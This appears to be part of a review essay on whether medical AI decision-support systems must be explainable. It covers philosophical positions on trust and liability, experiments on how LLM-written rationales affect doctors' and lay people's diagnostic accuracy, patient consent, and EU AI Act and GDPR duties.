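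Starke and Ienca divide good reasons for trust into internal and external ones. Internal reasons come from an explanation showing that the system's reasoning resembles a human's. External reasons come from rigorous testing and proper regulation. Patients who cannot assess the tests themselves may rely on a regulator's approval, so their trust can be justified even if neither they nor their doctor has an explanation. The regulator then takes on part of the role that Schleidgen gives to the doctor.

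But a regulator approves a system, not each of its outputs. Starke and Ienca describe a trustworthy system that gives dangerous advice in one case, and they think it would be a mistake to disregard all its suggestions because of it. A doctor who can see where the advice went wrong can reject it and keep using the system, but a certificate would not enable her to do this.

### Who answers for an error nobody could foresee

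Strange errors also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. On most philosophical accounts, people are to blame for harm only if they knew the likely results of their action and knew that those results mattered morally. The engineers who build a network may know that it will make strange errors, but not what those errors will be or how bad they will be. Ignorance does not excuse people who neglected to find out, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that these engineers could not have found out, because nobody yet has a general theory of which inputs lead to such errors.

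They consider a rule that would keep the strangest systems out of hospitals. Scientists would agree on a measure of how far apart two answers are, based on how similar people judge them to be, and then set a maximum distance δ. A hospital could use a system only if no possible input produced an answer farther than δ from the truth. But no one can test every input, so in practice the rule would only require thorough testing, which developers already try to do. If the rule did exclude many systems, hospitals would probably lose some accurate ones and be left with others that are less strange but more often wrong.

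A better theory of these errors might help, but *The strangest error*, a blog post written in reply, argues that one is probably impossible. It argues that any generalisation from past cases will miss some strange errors, and that whenever developers eliminate one, another will appear.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs still hold developers culpable for ordinary errors that careful testing would have revealed. They also hold developers, hospitals and doctors culpable if they conceal the risk of strange errors from patients who then come to harm. But one company often builds a general network that another group adapts for medicine, which makes it even harder to assign liability. They therefore recommend looking for ways to compensate injured patients without first establishing who is at fault, while still pursuing people who have acted badly. Even with compensation, some victims will want somebody punished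 when nobody deserves it, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

The proposal has a practical advantage for injured patients, who would not have to prove what kind of error occurred or who should have prevented it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs do not work out who would pay, or how to separate the harm caused by an error from the harm the illness would have caused anyway. Their argument also adds a task for Schleidgen's reason-giver, since a doctor who recommends using a system should tell the patient that it may fail in ways nobody can predict. She may share the blame if she does not.

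### The wider debate

The contributors differ partly because they have different people and different kinds of understanding in mind.

| Position | Who must understand | What they must understand | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleidgen in 2023 | Doctors | The system, in a sense he does not define | To give patients reasons for using it |
| Hatherley and colleagues | Doctors, where possible | The system and its outputs | To use the outputs well |
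| Haselager and colleagues | Doctors | The evidence for and against their own decision | To keep control of the decision |
| Rathkopf and Heinrichs | Developers, doctors and patients | That the system may make strange errors | To take account of the risk |
| Wolkenstein | Doctors and patients, with other safeguards | The system's record and any other evidence | To avoid deferring blindly |
| Starke and Ienca | Anyone who trusts the system | Why it deserves trust | To trust it for a good reason |

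Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) surveyed the debate more widely in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*. In April 2024 they searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English, published since 2016, that took a position on whether medical decision support systems must be explainable and gave reasons for it. They found 1,662 records and kept 44 papers. Only one person screened the records, a method that can miss up to 13% of relevant work.

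Seventeen of the papers hold that explainability is required. Seventeen reject the requirement outright, and ten say it depends on the context, such as the risk to the patient or the lack of an alternative. Freyer and colleagues count these ten as opponents, which makes 27 papers against the requirement and 17 for it, and conclude that there is no clear agreement.

The supporters argue that explanations help people find biases, that trust depends on them, and that without them neither developers nor doctors can fairly be held responsible for harm. The opponents repeat London's points about accuracy and poorly understood treatments, and add that post-hoc explanations can create false confidence. On responsibility, they reply that a doctor who disagrees with an unexplained recommendation can ask another doctor for a second opinion. Eight papers say that informed consent, shared decisions and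 patient autonomy require explainability, while seven say it is enough to be open about such matters as the system's risks, benefits and training data.

The totals are poor evidence of who is right. Freyer and colleagues count two companion papers by the same team separately. They list a paper Durán wrote with Jongsma among the opponents and one he wrote alone among the supporters. They also place Hatherley and colleagues among those who would allow only interpretable models, although Hatherley and colleagues expressly decline to rule out opaque ones. Freyer and colleagues concede that the two sides may agree more than the totals suggest, because what one author calls explainability another may call transparency.

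Schleidgen's work is not among the 44 papers, which are all journal articles, and his position would be hard to classify. Freyer and colleagues define explainability as a relation that includes the person who receives the explanation, but they do not sort the papers by who that person is. Schleidgen belongs with the opponents on explanations for patients. He is especially close to Rueda and colleagues, who hold that doctors can meet their duty to inform by giving the rationale for adopting the system. He is nearer to the supporters on explanations for doctors. One of them, Holm, thinks doctors have a responsibility to consider the best available evidence about a patient and suggests that this requires explanations.

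*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* also describes an unresolved controversy between two camps. It attributes the stalemate partly to a lack of empirical data and recommends judging explainability case by case, because an explanation that helps with one system may be of little use with another.

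## Whether explanations help doctors, and what patients must be told

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 supply some of the missing data. In most of them, researchers gave doctors AI advice in different forms and counted how often the doctors were right. Much of the advice came from large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary sentences.

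### Experiments with doctors

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

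| Output the doctors saw | Model's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | How often doctors followed a wrong diagnosis with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

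The step-by-step group also scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group given a plain diagnosis. Doctors in the two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, so this comparison does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors catch the model's errors. The step-by-step group followed correct advice more often, and the gap was widest where the model had reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. In those cases, doctors followed the step-by-step version 94.0% of the time and the plain one 81.2%. This raised their scores, but a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis because of faulty reasoning may repeat that reasoning to the patient.

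Part of the lead also came from better advice, because the model was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. Doctors followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so that extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Another analysis, which adjusted statistically for the model's correctness, still favoured the step-by-step reasoning.

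Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found no gain in accuracy from explanations. In their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 153 primary care doctors each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. Some doctors saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written rationale. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction and confidence alone and by 17.7 with a rationale added, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant.

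The rationale did help doctors judge when they were right. Among those who saw one, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This matters for Schleidgen's reason-giver, who should be able to tell a patient how sure she is.

Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, but doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. Among doctors with written rationales, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

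In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how plausible support can mislead. They tested an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. With its help, 46 physicians in dermatology went from 70.8% to 82.6% correct. But in some cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

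These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. A citation also does not explain how a system works, though it is the kind of reason a doctor might give a patient.

The wider literature is mixed on whether explanations help doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight doctors gave to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. A scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, is somewhat more positive. It describes 11 studies in which doctors' trust matched the AI's competence, though over-reliance sometimes occurred in three of them, and lists relevant, good explanations among the factors that helped. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*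 (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% thought it important that AI explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

The main limitation of these experiments for Schleidgen's argument is that they measured only diagnoses and reliance. A test of his claim about reason-giving would have to study what doctors then tell their patients.

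### What a written rationale reveals

A rationale can be medically sensible without showing how the system reached its answer. In the dermatology study, one network classified the photograph, and a separate language model that had no part in the classification wrote a post-hoc explanation of the result. In one case the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, a standard warning sign of melanoma.

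The radiology experiment looks more promising because the same model produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning. But in the example Spitzer and colleagues print, the reasons come after the diagnosis, as they would if they were produced to justify a diagnosis already made. They also acknowledge evidence that such explanations can fail to reflect how the model reached its decision, and so be of little help in verifying its reasoning.

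Whether this matters depends on what the doctor is giving reasons for. In the printed example, a woman has masses in her liver and a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years. The model suggests a melanoma of the eye that has spread. A radiologist can check each of these findings on the scans and judge whether they support the diagnosis. If they do, the radiologist has a good reason to give the patient, even if the model reached its answer some other way.

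But Schleidgen's doctor must give reasons for *using the system*, and an unfaithful rationale is not enough for that. In the earlier screening example, a network mistook surgical scars for tumours. A language model could easily describe a suspicious shadow on the same scan and never mention the scar. The doctor would learn nothing about the fault, and she might trust the system more. To justify relying on it, she would need either a faithful explanation or test results. Developers can provide test results for any black box they have tested properly, but they can't always provide a faithful explanation.

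### Checking advice without an explanation

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reject some writers' view that a doctor who acts on unexplained advice fails in her duty to check it. They judge due diligence by the quality of the doctor's decision process. A doctor who consults a system need not agree with it and can weigh its output against the patient's history, symptoms and other tests.

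Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them responsibly by considering whether they suit the patient. Blackman and Veerapen prefer this comparison to the popular one with MRI scanners, because radiologists understand the physics of MRI even if the doctors who read their reports do not. The comparison with guidelines is helpful but imperfect, because a doctor can read a guideline, see which patients it covers and look up who wrote it, but she cannot inspect the rule that a black box applied to her patient.

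On informed consent, they compare black-box diagnoses to idiopathic ones, meaning diagnoses of conditions with no known cause, for which patients consent to treatment all the time. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. But this comparison conflates not knowing what caused a disease with not knowing why the patient is thought to have it. A doctor who cannot say what caused a disease can usually still give her reasons for the diagnosis, such as tests that excluded the alternatives, whereas with a black box those reasons may be missing.

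Blackman and Veerapen also offer a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other information, she can explain her choice without an explanation from the system. If she has none, she cannot assess the system's explanation. The second claim seems too strong. A doctor with no independent evidence of a tumour may still recognise that a faithful heat map is highlighting a surgical scar.

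Doctors don't always accept AI advice as given, and they can improve on it when it is weak. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Always following the AI system's single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3%, often by adjusting poor advice into something better. Unaided physicians chose it in 47.1%, which was not significantly lower.

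Other experiments are more worrying, because wrong advice misled even very experienced doctors and doctors trained in AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* covers a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse. Blackman and Veerapen are right that doctors can check unexplained advice, but a hospital cannot assume that they will.

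Blackman and Veerapen also argue that because explainable systems are a subset of all possible systems, the best explainable system can perform at most as well as the best system overall. This is true of systems on their own but, as Hatherley and colleagues argued, doctors might still perform better with an explainable system.

A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 suggests how much could be at stake. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI describes a system called MAI-DxO that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, while generalist physicians with reference materials managed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If a hospital had to give up the system and rely on doctors alone, it would lose up to 47 correct diagnoses per 100 very hard cases and up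 to 33 per 100 typical ones.

Those are upper limits, because a hospital might use a more explainable system instead and lose only the difference between the two. What counts as an explanation could also make a large practical difference, and Schleidgen leaves his "specific sense" undefined. Doctors could look at the questions and tests that led to a diagnosis even if nobody can trace the computation behind them. The hospital could keep the system if a rule accepted this as an explanation, but not if the rule required the full computation.

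### What patients need to know

Xu and colleagues also asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether a mole in a photograph was cancerous. When the AI was right, a prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and a prediction with a written rationale raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, a prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and one with a rationale lowered it by 21.1.

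The rationales made people follow the AI more, whether or not they should have. This helped on average because the AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases. If the effects stayed the same size, a rationale would do better than a bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Xu told Adam Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form their opinion.

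This gives some support to the first half of Schleidgen's view. Informed consent requires understanding, and an explanation that mainly makes patients more compliant does not provide it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the volunteers diagnosed moles without a doctor to correct misleading explanations.

Even if patients do not need the system explained, researchers disagree about whether doctors must tell them they are using it. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* (*Swiss Medical Weekly*), Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues draw on interviews with doctors and AI experts and an analysis of Swiss law. They argue that doctors generally need not mention a decision support system, any more than they mention other hospital software. Ursin and colleagues are stricter and would have doctors disclose AI in every case.

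Shaw and colleagues would require explicit consent in several situations:

- the AI makes the decision itself, as when it sets the dose of an anaesthetic;
- the hospital sends patient data to an outside company;
- the hospital departs from accepted practice, either by using AI in an unusual way or by not using it where it has become standard.

They also want doctors to discuss the AI's role when it favours a much riskier treatment and they disagree with it.

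On their account, using a system that decides for itself requires the patient's consent even if the doctor fully understands the system. Explainability still matters, because they think consent is particularly important when doctors do not understand why a system recommends something. One of their examples is a program that predicts from a normal heart recording that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The patient may then take blood thinners for life, which raise the risk of bleeding, and the doctor cannot verify the prediction. Formally the doctor still decides, but consent seems necessary because she cannot check the advice. Whether she can check it is a better test than whether the software "decides" or "supports". This test also fits Schleidgen's approach, since a doctor who has only the system's track record to go on should tell the patient so.

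### What European law requires

Two relevant EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and whose duties take effect in stages. The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the Act to software that helps intensive care units decide which patients to move, and found little in it that directly addresses the clinicians who make the decision.

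| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Make a high-risk system clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Assign trained, competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it plays a part in certain decisions about them |
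| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related provisions | Organisation using the data | Give meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions based solely on automated processing |

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, reads the AI Act as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations, but the Act's wording is narrower. The duties to inform and explain in Articles 26 and 86 cover systems listed in Annex III, including those used for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Software that reads scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it is listed there, so a patient with a suspicious scan will often have no claim under Article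 86.

The GDPR does not fill the gap. Ankolekar points out that its protection applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor normally makes the final decision. The doctor's involvement is meant to protect patients, but it also weakens their legal claim to an explanation.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for Annex III systems were to apply from August 2026 and those for AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both, so those dates may no longer hold.

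The AI Act broadly follows Schleidgen's division. It calls for the people who oversee a system to be able to interpret its output. Any explanation it grants patients concerns the system's role in the decision, not its inner workings. But the Act places these duties on companies and hospitals, and does not require doctors to give patients reasons. Any such duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as national rules on informed consent.

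Neither law settles what a good explanation for patients contains. Ankolekar suggests telling them what the system recommends, its confidence level and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A doctor could give patients nearly all of this information even if the system were a well-tested black box.

### Schleidgen's 2026 review

Schleidgen returned to the ethics and law of medical AI in an invited review with Friedrich, which the European Federation of Internal Medicine lists with a publication date of 26 August 2026. Only the abstract is available there. In it, Schleidgen and Friedrich (2026) say they will discuss autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, as well as legal frameworks for liability, data protection, regulatory compliance and algorithmic transparency. They take no position on any of these, and they do not mention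 informed consent or the doctor's role as reason-giver. The abstract therefore does not show whether Schleidgen still holds his 2023 view.
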